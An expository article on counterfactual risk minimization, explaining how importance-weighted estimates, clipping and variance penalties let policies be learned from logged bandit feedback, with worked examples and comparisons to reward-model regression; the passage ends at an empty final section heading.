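# Counterfactual risk minimization: learning policies from logged bandit feedback

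## How can old logs score a policy that was never run?

Counterfactual risk minimization (CRM) is a machine-learning method for training a decision rule from logs that record feedback only on the actions an earlier system took. Adith Swaminathan and Thorsten Joachims of Cornell University introduced it in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015). The method reweights the logged outcomes to estimate how a new rule would have done in the old system's place, and it penalizes rules whose estimates rest on little data. Search engines, advertising systems, recommenders, and chatbots with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons produce such logs at almost no cost.

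The reweighting is much older than CRM, and the rest of the method stands or falls with it.

### What a log holds

A system receives a *context* x, such as a question, and responds with an *action* y, such as an answer. A *policy* π gives each action a probability π(y|x) in each context. A policy can be deterministic, giving one action probability 1 in each context. The *logging policy* π0 is the policy that chose the actions in the log, and the *propensity* p = π0(y|x) of a logged action is the probability with which π0 chose it. Feedback is a *loss* δ(x,y), scaled here from -1 (best) to 0 (worst). The *reward* is -δ, so a thumbs-up is a loss of -1 and a reward of 1. The goal of learning is to find a policy with low *risk* R(π), which is its expected loss over the contexts that arrive and the actions it would draw.

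Ordinary supervised learning starts from labelled examples, each a context paired with its correct answer. If a photograph is labelled "cat", we can compute the loss of any classifier, including one written later, by running it on the photograph and comparing its output with the label. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, call this replaying the data. We can't do this with a log entry (x, y, δ, p). If the system showed answer A and the user liked it, we don't know how the user would have responded to answer B. Swaminathan and Joachims call such data incomplete, because each context comes with the outcome of only one action, and biased, because the actions that the old system favoured fill most of the log.

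The bias can give the worse option a better average outcome in the logs. Bottou and colleagues describe a 1986 study of 700 kidney-stone patients, in which open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Doctors had mostly given the less invasive procedure to patients with small stones, who do better under either treatment. Open surgery had the higher success rate both for small stones (93% to 87%) and for large stones (73% to 69%).

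### The estimate

What one wants to know is how the system would have performed if a different policy had been in charge during the same period. The remedy is to count a logged outcome more heavily when the new policy would take that action more often than the old one did, and less heavily when it would take it more rarely. The derivation needs two lines:

R(π) = E[ Σ π(y|x) · δ(x,y) ]

R(π) = E[ Σ π0(y|x) · w(x,y) · δ(x,y) ], with w(x,y) = π(y|x) / π0(y|x)

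Here Σ adds up over the possible actions and E averages over contexts. The first line is the definition of risk. The second multiplies and divides by π0(y|x), which changes nothing in value but a good deal in practice: it is an average over actions that the *logging* policy draws, and the log is a sample of exactly such draws. Replacing the expectation by an average over the n log entries gives the inverse propensity scoring (IPS) estimate:

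R̂(π) = (1/n) Σ δᵢ · π(yᵢ|xᵢ) / pᵢ

The ratio π(yᵢ|xᵢ)/pᵢ is the *importance weight* of entry i. By the second line, every term in the sum has expected value R(π), so the average does too, at any sample size. The estimate is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that if we repeated the logging period many times and computed a new estimate each time, the estimates would average out to the true risk. The calculation needs only the log and the new policy's probabilities for the logged actions, so we don't have to run the new policy or model what users like.

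In the kidney stone data, surgery went to 87 of the 357 patients with small stones and 263 of the 343 with large ones, so the correction weights each surgical success by 357/87, about 4.1, in the first group and by 343/263, about 1.3, in the second. The reweighted success rates are 83% for surgery and 78% for the less invasive procedure, the reverse of the raw figures. This calculation assumes that stone size is the only factor that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. That assumption is unnecessary when a system draws its actions at random and records the probabilities.

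The first requirement is that the logged propensities be correct. If the log records a propensity of 0.2 for an action whose true propensity was 0.4, its outcomes get twice the weight they should. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, derive the general form of this bias, which vanishes only as the recorded probabilities approach the true ones. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, report that logging propensities is not standard practice in technology companies, because calculating them for a large catalogue takes a lot of computation and a system can often draw an item without calculating its probability.

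The other condition is *coverage*, which means that the logging policy must give some probability to every action the new policy might take. An action with no probability never appears in the log and adds nothing to the sum, so when losses run from -1 to 0, it gets the worst possible score. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that, without coverage, it is easy to construct cases where learning stays suboptimal however large the log grows. In practice, a nonzero probability is not enough, and *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) states that the logging policy must have explored the actions *sufficiently*. A system that always gives the same answer to the same question fails this condition for every policy but its own, so learning from its logs requires extra assumptions.

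The estimate also applies only to the period of the log and the contexts that arrived then, and it assumes that people would not have adapted to the new policy. Bottou and colleagues make this assumption explicit by asking what a change would have done "without incurring user or advertiser reactions".

### Where the idea came from, and how well it does

*Importance sampling*, which predates web logs, got its name in Monte Carlo simulation, the practice of computing quantities from random draws. *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling* (2022) traces the term to work by Herman Kahn around a symposium in Los Angeles in mid-1949. According to a footnote from the period, the statistician W. Edwards Deming remarked that survey samplers had known the method for years under another name. In 1952 Horvitz and Thompson gave survey sampling its standard version, which weights each sampled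 unit in inverse proportion to its chance of entering the sample.

The word *propensity* comes from *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983), which defined the propensity score as the probability that a person receives a treatment, given that person's observed characteristics. The paper described estimating treatment effects as, in a sense, a missing-data problem, because each patient receives one treatment and the response to the other is not observed. A log is similarly missing the responses to answers that were not shown.

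These ideas came to machine learning through online advertising. In *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010) estimated propensities from advertising logs that held no recorded randomization. Bottou and colleagues describe a large test run two years later on Microsoft's search engine Bing. The test varied the reserve, the minimum score an ad must reach to appear in the prominent block on the results page. For five weeks the system multiplied the reserves on each page by a random factor that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. From the resulting 22 million pages, they estimated how many ads, clicks and dollars per page Bing would have seen with higher or lower reserves, leaving out the few entries with the most extreme weights. Over the same period, a second slice of traffic of equal size ran with reserves about 18% lower, and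 the figures measured there closely matched the estimates. The randomization slightly increased the number of ads per page but did not significantly change clicks or revenue.

This tests the method about as directly as possible, but under easy conditions. The experimenters varied only one number, and an 18% cut is well inside the range they had explored. The confidence intervals widened sharply towards the edges of that range.

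Companies still work this way. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix compares models that pick the artwork for a title. A small share of traffic goes to a policy that chooses among the candidate images at random with known probabilities, and the IPS estimates use only that share. Kong and colleagues consider the exact propensities the most important reason that their offline figures track live results. One redesigned model gained 2.2% and 1.7% offline on two of five display formats but made no significant difference in a live test. Another gained between 1.1% and 5.7% offline on three formats, and it was the only one to improve the live measure, by 0.127%. The offline estimates picked the right model but did not predict the size of the live gain.

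### Ten ratings

IPS does well when the log has millions of entries and the new policy is close to the old one. A log small enough to check by hand shows what happens otherwise.

Suppose there is one question and two possible answers, A and B. The logging policy shows A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Ten users rate what they see. A comes up seven times and gets four thumbs-up, and B comes up three times and gets three. Counting a thumbs-up as reward 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, the IPS estimates are these:

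| Policy | Weight of each A rating | Weight of each B rating | IPS reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 0 | 4 × 1.25 / 10 = 0.5 |
| Logging policy | 1 | 1 | (4 + 3) / 10 = 0.7 |
| Always B | 0 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 3 × 5 / 10 = 1.5 |

The last figure, one and a half thumbs-up per question for "always B", is impossible because no policy can earn more than one. The arithmetic is correct. The logging policy shows B one time in five, so each showing of B counts as five questions. B was expected to appear twice in the ten questions but appeared three times, so its showings count as fifteen questions.

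Nor does the figure contradict unbiasedness. Suppose that every user likes B, so that the true reward of "always B" is exactly 1. The estimate then depends only on how often B happens to come up in ten draws:

| Times B comes up | Probability | IPS reward of "always B" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 30% | 1 |
| 3 | 20% | 1.5 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 2 or more |

The estimates average 1 over all these cases, as expected from the theory. But a single log gives the correct estimate less than a third of the time, and slightly more often it gives one above the maximum possible reward. When the true reward is 1, each entry has a variance of (1 - p)/p, a special case of the formula in Dudík and colleagues. For B this variance is 4, so the estimate from ten ratings has a standard error of 0.63, which is large for a quantity between 0 and 1. An answer with propensity 0.01 would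 have a variance of 99 per entry and need about 25 times as many ratings for the same precision.

Even uniform exploration has this effect when there are many actions. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, notes that if the logging policy picks uniformly among K actions, the weighting expands the range of rewards from 0 to 1 to 0 to K. In a simulated example in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), small logs from a uniform policy often gave extremely low or high estimates for a policy that used only the ten best actions.

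*Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) revisits Basu's circus, an older statisticians' joke on the subject. A circus owner wants the total weight of 50 elephants but is willing to weigh only one. The circus statistician, who insists on an unbiased method, gives Sambo, an elephant of average size, a 99% chance of selection and each of the other 49 a chance of 1 in 4,900. The method estimates the herd's total by dividing the selected elephant's weight by its chance of selection. The estimate is therefore barely more than Sambo's own weight if Sambo is selected, and 4,900 times Jumbo's weight if Jumbo is. The errors would cancel over endless repetitions, but the owner makes only one draw.

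### Judging one policy, searching over many

Dudík and colleagues distinguish *policy evaluation*, which estimates the value of a given policy, from *policy optimization*, which looks for the best policy available. The proof of unbiasedness covers the evaluation of a policy fixed before anyone looks at the log, but not a policy that someone picked because its estimate was high.

In the ten-rating example, a policy that shows B with probability q gets an IPS reward of 0.5 + q. The estimate exceeds the maximum possible reward of 1 once q is above 0.5, and it peaks at 1.5 for "always B", the policy furthest from what the system did. B may well be the better answer, since three out of three beats four out of seven. But a search that maximizes the estimate would choose "always B" based on only three ratings and would report an impossible reward.

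Any search over noisy scores tends to overrate the winner. If a hundred policies are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the top scorer will look about 0.25 better than it is. With IPS, the errors also vary greatly in size between policies and are largest for those that favour rarely logged actions. Bottou and colleagues call it unwise to maximize the raw estimate because the maximum may fall on a setting with little data in the log. They add that an ordinary confidence interval, valid for one policy fixed in advance, is likely to fail for the winner of a search. A guarantee for the winner has to hold for all the candidates at once.

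Strehl and colleagues proved one such guarantee for a finite set of candidates. It bounds how far the winner can fall short of the best candidate whose actions all have a propensity above some floor. With exact propensities, a floor of 0.2, a thousand candidates and 100,000 log entries, the shortfall is at most 0.07 on the 0-to-1 reward scale, with 95% confidence. Increasing the number of candidates to a million raises the bound only to 0.09. With the original thousand candidates, lowering the floor to 0.01 raises it to 1.46, which is useless because the shortfall can't exceed 1.

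Having many candidate policies adds little error by itself, but rarely logged actions can add a great deal. Earlier propensity-based methods, as Swaminathan and Joachims describe them, scored a small set of candidate policies one by one and kept the best. CRM uses gradient descent to search infinite families of policies, and some candidate will almost always favor actions that look better in the log by chance. Swaminathan and Joachims argue that such a search needs more than an unbiased estimate. It must also account for how much the variance of the estimate differs from policy to policy.

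## Why choose a policy directly instead of predicting rewards first?

A more obvious way to learn from a log is to use ordinary regression on the logged rewards to fit a *reward model*, a function r̂(x,y) that predicts the reward of any action y in any context x. This method needs no importance weights. In each new context, the system takes the action with the highest predicted reward, so its policy is *greedy* with respect to the model. CRM instead searches a fixed class Π of policies for the one with the best estimated risk.

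Predicting rewards first is a natural idea, and the evidence on how well it generalizes is more mixed than Swaminathan and Joachims suggest. They give this regression approach one sentence, describing it as "known to not generalize well". A better argument for policy search is that the operator of a system built the logging policy and can record its probabilities, while nobody has a formula for what users like. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues make this point about advertising, web search and content recommendation in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015).

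### Three contexts and a straight line

Suppose that contexts 0, 1 and 2 are equally common. Answer A always earns a reward of 0.5, and answer B earns 0 in context 0 and 0.6 in the other two. The logging policy shows each answer half the time, and the log is so long that random error plays no part. A regression that models B's reward as a straight line then gives these predictions:

| | Context 0 | Context 1 | Context 2 |
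|---|---|---|---|
| True reward of A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True reward of B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Predicted reward of B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The greedy policy shows A in contexts 0 and 1 and B in context 2, for an average reward of 0.533. B is also the better answer in context 1, so the rule "B from context 1 up" earns more, 0.567. With unlimited data, a search over the four threshold rules finds this rule, because their IPS estimates equal their true values: 0.4 for "always B", 0.567 for "B from context 1 up", 0.533 for "B from context 2 up" and 0.5 for "never B".

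The regression fails because it is a *realizable* method, one that assumes its class of reward models can represent the true rewards. *Beyond UCB* (2020) sets out this standard assumption, along with the class of greedy policies that a class of reward models induces. An *agnostic* method aims for the best policy in a given class whatever the true rewards are. Girard, Bibaut and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits*, draw the same line between value-based methods, which model rewards, and policy-based ones, which don't. (*Contextual bandits* is the field's name for problems where feedback covers only the action taken.)

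A straight line that predicts 0, 0.6 and 1.2 for B leads to the best policy here. Regression does not produce this line because its average squared error is 0.12, against 0.02 for the fitted line. All of that error comes from context 2, where the line predicts twice B's true reward but B is the right choice anyway. Squared error penalizes a wrong prediction by the size of the error, whether or not it changes the decision.

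The fitted line also depends on where the log has data. Suppose the logging policy showed B in only 5% of visits to context 2 and in half of visits to the other contexts. The regression would then predict 0.04, 0.52 and 1.00, and the greedy policy would correctly show B in context 1. The policy would improve by luck, even though the prediction for context 2 would be far worse.

When a system keeps learning from its own choices, a poorly specified reward model can alternate between leading to good choices and bad ones. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (2021) simulates a problem with two actions in which the algorithm FALCON+ fits a linear model to rewards that are not linear. Skewed data for one action worsen the fit, which leads to mistakes. Those mistakes make the data less skewed, the fit recovers, and the cycle repeats.

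A richer model would remove the error. With three contexts, it could average B's rewards separately in each. But real contexts rarely repeat, so a richer model usually needs more data, although the comparison changes with very large networks.

### What the guarantees cover

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, set the guarantee that Strehl and colleagues proved for a finite set of policies beside one for regression. Both bound the *regret*, which is how much less reward the learned policy earns than the best one:

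Policy search: regret of order (1/τ) · √(log|Π| / n)

Regression: regret of order (1/√τ) · √(log|Q| / n)

Here τ is the smallest propensity that the logging policy gives any action in any context, n is the number of log entries, and |Π| and |Q| are the numbers of candidate policies and candidate reward models. The regression bound compares the learned policy with the best policy of any kind, but it requires the class Q to be *well-specified*, meaning that Q contains the true reward function. The policy search bound does not require this, but it compares the learned policy only with the best policy in Π.

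If τ is 0.01, the factor in front is 100 for policy search and 10 for regression. Because n is under a square root, policy search would need 100 times as many log entries for the same bound. Part of this gap comes from the proof, which uses only the largest possible weight, 1/τ. *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini, 2023) cites a later bound for policy search that, like the regression bound, grows with the square root of the inverse propensity. It applies to policies that pick one action per context, and it depends on the propensities of the best policy's actions instead of the smallest propensity overall.

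The condition on Q is harder to avoid. When no model in Q is correct, Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound has extra terms of order √(ε/τ), where ε is the mean squared error of the best model in Q. These terms don't shrink as the log grows.

*The Offset Tree for Learning with Partial Labels* (Beygelzimer and Langford, 2008) explains where the square root comes from. Suppose the greedy policy picks an action whose reward is lower than the best action's by a gap g. The model must then have predicted at least as much reward for the worse action as for the better one. The smallest errors that allow this put both predictions midway between the two true rewards, each off by g/2. Averaged over k actions, the squared error is then g²/(2k), so the regret can be as large as √(2k × squared error). With ten actions, a mean squared error of 0.01 can reduce the reward by at most 0.45. The error in the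 three-context example is also 0.01. With two actions, that error allows a loss of up to 0.2, but the actual loss is 0.033.

The agnostic guarantee also has limits. The best policy in Π may be poor. If Π contains only "always A" and "always B", the search returns "always A", with its reward of 0.5, however much data there is. Enlarging Π helps, but it raises log|Π|, and as Gabbianelli and colleagues point out, hard problems need large classes. Both bounds are void if τ is zero, so being agnostic about rewards does not make up for missing coverage. The guarantee also assumes that we have found the policy with the best estimate in the whole class.

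### Policy search as classification

In the example, we searched by comparing four numbers. For larger policy classes, researchers turn the search into *cost-sensitive classification*, a supervised problem in which each training example has a cost for every label. The goal is to find the classifier with the lowest total cost. To turn a log entry into a training example, we assign the weighted loss δ/p to the logged action and 0 to all the others. For example, an entry from context 1 in which B had propensity 0.5 and earned 0.6 gets a cost of -1.2 for B and 0 for A. If a policy picks one action per context, its total cost is n times its IPS estimate, so the classifier with the lowest total cost is the policy with the lowest estimate, and existing classification software can search for it.

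The classification problem, however, is hard to solve exactly. A small shift in a decision boundary changes the total cost only if an example crosses the boundary, so the cost changes in jumps and gives an optimizer no slope to follow. Least-squares regression with a linear model, by contrast, has a smooth, bowl-shaped objective whose minimum is easy to compute. *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* (Foster, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) therefore considers it more realistic to assume a good routine for regression than for classification, and *Bypassing the Monster* (2020) calls classification routines computationally demanding. CRM gets a slope by searching over policies whose probabilities vary smoothly, but the search may still stop before it reaches the best one.

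Beygelzimer and Langford's method, the Offset Tree, breaks the choice among k actions into a knockout tournament of two-way choices. When a logged action earned less than half the maximum reward, the method treats the entry as evidence for the other action in the pair. They proved that the policy's regret is at most k - 1 times that of the two-way classifier, and that no other reduction to two-way classification can guarantee a smaller multiple.

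They then tested the Offset Tree against regression on 13 public classification datasets, hiding all feedback except whether one chosen label was right. It had a lower error rate than every regression method they tried on 11 of the 13. On a set of handwritten digits, for example, its error rate was 16.5%, compared with 19.5% for the best regression method. Simple importance-weighted classification beat regression about as often. Swaminathan and Joachims cite this study for their verdict on regression. The study used regression trees from a standard software package, deliberately without tuning, so it provides little evidence about a carefully built reward model.

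### Correcting a reward model with weights

A reward model can also improve a policy search. The *doubly robust* estimate starts from the model's predictions and uses importance weights only to correct their errors. With rᵢ for the logged reward, it reads:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σ_y π(y|xᵢ) · r̂(xᵢ,y) + (π(yᵢ|xᵢ)/pᵢ) · (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ,yᵢ)) ]

The first part inside the brackets is the model's predicted reward for policy π in context xᵢ. The second part, the correction, is the model's error on the logged action multiplied by the importance weight. If the propensities are right, they cancel against the logging policy's probabilities, as in IPS, so the correction is on average Σ_y π(y|x) · (true reward − predicted reward). Adding this to the first part cancels the predictions and leaves the policy's true expected reward, however bad the model is.

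In context 1 of the example, the straight line predicts a reward of 0.4 for B, but the true reward is 0.6. For a policy that always shows B, a log entry for A contributes 0.4, because the policy gives A no weight. A log entry for B contributes 0.4 + 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.8. Each case occurs half the time, so the average is 0.6, which is B's true reward.

The estimator is called doubly robust because it is also unbiased if the reward model is right and the propensities are wrong. Dudík and colleagues show that when both are wrong, the bias depends on the product of the two errors. In this example, if the log records a propensity of 0.4 when the true value was 0.5, the doubly robust estimate averages 0.65, IPS averages 0.75, and the reward model alone still gives 0.4.

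The variance usually falls as well. With correct propensities, the IPS entries in the example are 0 or 1.2, and the doubly robust ones are 0.4 or 0.8, so their spread is a third as large. The improvement is limited because a reward model can't predict the randomness in individual ratings. Suppose an answer with propensity 0.01 gets a thumbs-up from 60% of users. The variance per entry is about 60 with IPS, and even a perfect reward model only reduces it to 24.

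Dudík and colleagues compared doubly robust estimates with IPS estimates on nine classification datasets with simulated logs, in which the logging policy picked labels uniformly at random. Doubly robust estimates gave better classifiers on all nine, with two quite different learning algorithms. The comparison put IPS at somewhat of a disadvantage because the IPS version gave every label that the log did not show a loss of 0, the best possible value in that test. The learning test also left out regression on its own, because its estimates of a given policy had been much worse in an earlier test. Swaminathan and Joachims built CRM on IPS, but they note that their results hold equally for doubly robust estimates.

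### Where regression does better

Regression has lower variance because it never divides by a propensity. In the log of ten ratings, IPS estimated an impossible reward of 1.5 for "always B". A reward model that averages the ratings of each answer estimates a reward of 1 for B and 0.57 for A. The estimate for B is still based on three ratings, but it is a possible value.

An assumption about the rewards can greatly reduce errors when it is true. Beygelzimer and Langford ran two versions of the Offset Tree on 673,768 news articles that a simple rule could sort almost perfectly. The agnostic version had an error rate of 18.6%. The other version assumed that a perfect rule existed, so it could drop the importance weights and explore less, and its error rate was 10.72%.

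A reward model can also score actions that are absent from the log, if they share features with logged actions. IPS can't do this, and reward models for language models depend on it because almost every answer they score is new. Hu, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback*, measured how much this shared structure helps. In their simulation, a traveller crosses a grid of 40 road segments by one of 70 routes, and the log records only the total travel cost of the route taken. Because routes share segments, each trip provides information about many other routes. With 400 logged trips, a regression that used this structure chose routes with a travel cost 3.3% above the best possible, compared with 15% for a regression that treated the 70 routes as unrelated actions.

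Hu and colleagues also ran the two approaches with deliberately wrong models. Their policy search used one model to generate candidate policies and another to estimate what those policies would cost. A wrong model here is one that leaves out two terms of the true cost function:

| Method | Model that generates policies | Model that estimates costs | Excess cost, 400 trips | Excess cost, 1,600 trips |
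|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Right | Same model | 3.3% | 0.35% |
| Regression | Wrong | Same model | 11.0% | 8.3% |
| Policy search | Wrong | Right | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| Policy search | Right | Wrong | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| Policy search | Wrong | Wrong | 9.9% | 7.4% |

Policy search works very well even with a crude class of policies, but it loses most of its advantage over regression when the estimates of the policies' costs are wrong. Doubly robust estimates recovered only about one percentage point of that loss. Pure weighting, the counterpart of IPS in this problem, needs no cost model, but its variance was so high that it did significantly worse than the other forms of policy search. The case for policy search therefore depends on having estimates that are both unbiased and reasonably stable, and importance weights alone provide unbiasedness but not stability.

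Regression also has a theoretical advantage when its model is right. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, proved that in problems like this one, fitting a model and acting on it can approach the optimum significantly faster than optimizing decisions directly. This is possible because a prediction error does harm only if it reverses the order of two actions. If the best action leads by 0.2, errors below 0.1 on each action do not change which one is chosen, and as data accumulate, the errors become small enough in more and more contexts. A clear gap between the best action and the rest can also speed up policy search. Hu and colleagues (2024) proved a fast rate for policy search from logs, but only if the class contains the best policy of all and the cost estimates are accurate enough. Girard and colleagues proved the first fast rate for competing with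 the best policy in a class that may lack the overall best. Their result applies to a learner that collects its own data, and it requires that any policy with nearly the best reward also choose nearly the same actions as the best policy in the class.

Experiments have not settled which approach works better. Foster and Gentile (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, say that reward-modelling algorithms perform well in practice but warn that they can fail when the model is wrong. Foster, Agarwal and colleagues found that their regression-based method, RegCB, was generally as good as or better than its rivals, including agnostic methods. On 100 datasets, Girard and colleagues' policy-based method did significantly better than a version of RegCB on 57 and significantly worse on 4. In both comparisons, researchers tested their own method against other people's, and the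 learners chose their own actions as they went.

Girard and colleagues also compared methods on fixed logs, which is the problem CRM addresses. Every method did worse as the logging policy concentrated on fewer actions, but their own method always stayed ahead of regression, doubly robust learning and plain importance-weighted classification. Its lead was especially clear when coverage was weak or the reward model was wrong. It searches for a policy directly, but it caps the importance weights in the IPS estimate and, like CRM, adds a penalty for variance.

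## How does penalizing variance make learning from logs safer?

A search for the policy with the lowest IPS estimate tends to select one whose low estimate comes from a few heavily weighted log entries. CRM limits the weight of any single entry and adds a penalty for uncertainty to each policy's estimated risk. A policy with an excellent but unreliable estimate can then rank below one whose estimate is slightly worse but based on more data.

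### Clipping

A log entry with a propensity of 0.001 can count as much as a thousand ordinary ones. *Clipping* prevents this by lowering every importance weight above a constant M to M:

R̂_M(π) = (1/n) Σ δᵢ · min(M, π(yᵢ|xᵢ)/pᵢ)

The price is bias, because a clipped entry no longer stands for all the contexts it should represent. Take the earlier log of ten ratings, in which the policy "always B" gives each rating of B a weight of 5. If every user likes B, the true reward of this policy is 1, and its estimates from ten ratings behave like this:

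| Cap M | Average estimate | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The last column combines bias and random error. A cap of 4 reduces the total error, while a cap of 2 adds more error through bias than it removes by reducing random error.

Losses are never above 0, so clipping can only bias an estimate towards 0, the worst possible value. The true risk R(π) is therefore at most R_M(π), the average of the clipped estimate over many logs. On average, clipping doesn't make a policy look better than it is.

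Other methods clip differently. Strehl and colleagues raise small propensities to a floor. Bottou and colleagues set weights above a cap to zero, which makes the bias easy to bound. They use the fifth-largest weight in the data as the cap, although the theory strictly requires choosing it before seeing the data. If the weights average 0.9 after clipping, the log covers about 90% of what the new policy would do, and with rewards between 0 and 1 the missing 10% can add between 0 and 0.1 to the estimate. They report this range separately from the ordinary sampling error because more data of the same kind can reduce a large sampling error, but reducing a large missing share requires a logging policy that explores more.

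Clipping alone does not stop a search from choosing badly. In the ten-rating example with a cap of 4, the policy with the highest clipped estimate shows B 80% of the time. Its estimated reward is 1.3, which is still impossible.

### Some estimates are more reliable than others

The cap on weights is the same for every policy, but the remaining error is largest for policies that prefer rarely logged actions, because their estimates depend on a few log entries with weights near the cap.

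The usual tools of learning theory ignore this difference. *Hoeffding's inequality*, the standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, uses only the range of the data. For weighted losses between -M and 0, it gives every policy the same margin of error, proportional to M/√n. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, describe the result as a "uniformly blurred view" of the candidates. *Bennett's inequality* does better because its margin shrinks with the variance, but it needs the true variance, which nobody knows. Maurer and Pontil proved a version that uses the variance observed in the sample. For n independent values between 0 and 1 with sample variance V̂, the following holds with probability at least 1 - α:

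true mean - sample mean ≤ √(2 · V̂ · ln(2/α) / n) + 7 · ln(2/α) / (3(n - 1))

This is an *empirical Bernstein bound*. Everything on the right-hand side can be calculated from the data.

### The 2015 bound

Swaminathan and Joachims carried this bound over to logs. With probability at least 1 - α, the following holds for every policy π in the class Π at the same time, as long as the log has at least 16 entries:

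R(π) ≤ R̂_M(π) + √(18 · V̂(π) · Q / n) + 15 · M · Q / (n - 1)

The first term on the right is the clipped estimate, and the second is the margin for random error. V̂(π) is the sample variance of the weighted losses δᵢ · min(M, π(yᵢ|xᵢ)/pᵢ), so √(V̂(π)/n) is the standard error of the clipped estimate. Policies with noisier estimates therefore get a wider margin. The third term is the same for all policies. It grows with the cap M and shrinks quickly as the log gets longer.

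Q measures the *capacity* of the class, meaning how many really different policies it contains. It equals ln(10 · N/α), where N is a *covering number*. Given any 2n log entries, N is the number of representatives needed so that every policy in Π has nearly the same weighted loss as one of them on every entry. Two losses are nearly the same if they differ by at most 1/n after being divided by M. An infinite class can have a finite covering number because many of its policies are almost indistinguishable on a finite log. For a finite class, N is at most the number of policies.

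*Batch Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback through Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015), the longer journal version of their paper, gives the proof. The proof first rescales each weighted loss u, which lies between -M and 0, to 1 + u/M, which lies between 0 and 1. The empirical Bernstein bound then applies to any single policy.

It is harder to cover all policies at once, including the one a search picks after seeing the log. Imagine a second log of the same size from the same logging policy. If some policy's true risk is far above its bound on the first log, its estimate on the second log will probably be far above that bound too. So it is enough to show that estimates on the second log rarely exceed the first log's bounds by this much. Both logs come from the same source, so randomly swapping entries between them changes no probabilities. For one policy and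 a fixed pair of logs, the probability that a random swap produces such a large gap falls exponentially as the margin widens. On these 2n entries the whole class behaves like its N representatives, so the total chance of failure is at most N times the chance for one policy. This is why N appears inside a logarithm. Finally, multiplying everything by M restores the original scale, and the bound also holds for R(π) because R(π) is at most R_M(π).

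The table compares the bounds for a class of 1,000 policies, 100,000 log entries, a cap of 100 and 95% confidence. Each figure is the most by which the true risk can exceed the estimate. The first policy's weighted losses have a variance of 0.25, the highest possible for the logging policy. The second policy always takes actions that have propensity 0.01 and always succeed, which gives a variance of 99.

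| Bound | Policy like the logging policy | Policy that takes rare actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Empirical Bernstein, finite classes | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 2015 bound, also for infinite classes | 0.21 | 0.65 |

The 2015 bound has large constants, and a margin of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 is too wide to tell us much about how well a policy will do. Later researchers have proved much tighter bounds. The 2015 bound is still useful because its margin depends on variance, so it differs between the two policies, even though Hoeffding's inequality gives both the same margin.

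### From the bound to a training objective

Since the bound holds for all policies at once, we can search for the policy with the lowest upper bound on its risk. The third term plays no part in the choice because it is the same for every policy. Replacing the constant √(18Q) with an adjustable number λ gives the CRM objective:

minimize R̂_M(π) + λ · √(V̂(π)/n) over all π in Π

With λ = 0 this is plain IPS with clipping. Maurer and Pontil had proposed the same rule for ordinary learning problems under the name *sample variance penalization*.

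In the ten-rating example, a thumbs-up is a loss of -1 and a thumbs-down a loss of 0. Without clipping, the three policies score as follows, and the lowest score wins:

| Policy | IPS risk | Standard error | Score with λ = 1 | Score with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | -0.5 | 0.204 | -0.30 | -0.09 |
| Logging policy | -0.7 | 0.153 | -0.55 | -0.39 |
| Always B | -1.5 | 0.764 | -0.74 | 0.03 |

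"Always B" is chosen when λ is below about 1.31, and the logging policy is chosen above that. Three ratings of B are therefore enough to change the system only under a light penalty. For three candidates and 95% confidence, the empirical Bernstein bound corresponds to a λ of about 3.1, which would leave the system unchanged.

When the search includes all mixtures of A and B, the best policy changes more gradually as λ increases. "Always B" is best until λ reaches about 1.15. The best share of B then falls to 60% at λ = 1.2 and 27% at λ = 2, which is close to the logging policy's 20%.

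Faury, Tanielian and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, showed that the penalized score also equals a worst case over alternative versions of the log. Each version reweights the entries slightly, staying within a set chi-square distance of the original log, and each policy is scored on the version that is worst for it. The equality is exact when the penalty is small enough. For "always B" with λ = 1, the worst version reduces the weight of the three thumbs-up for B from 30% of the log to about 15%. The policy still wins with half its evidence removed, but it no longer wins at λ = 2, where the worst version removes practically all of that evidence.

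### What the penalty protects, and what it costs

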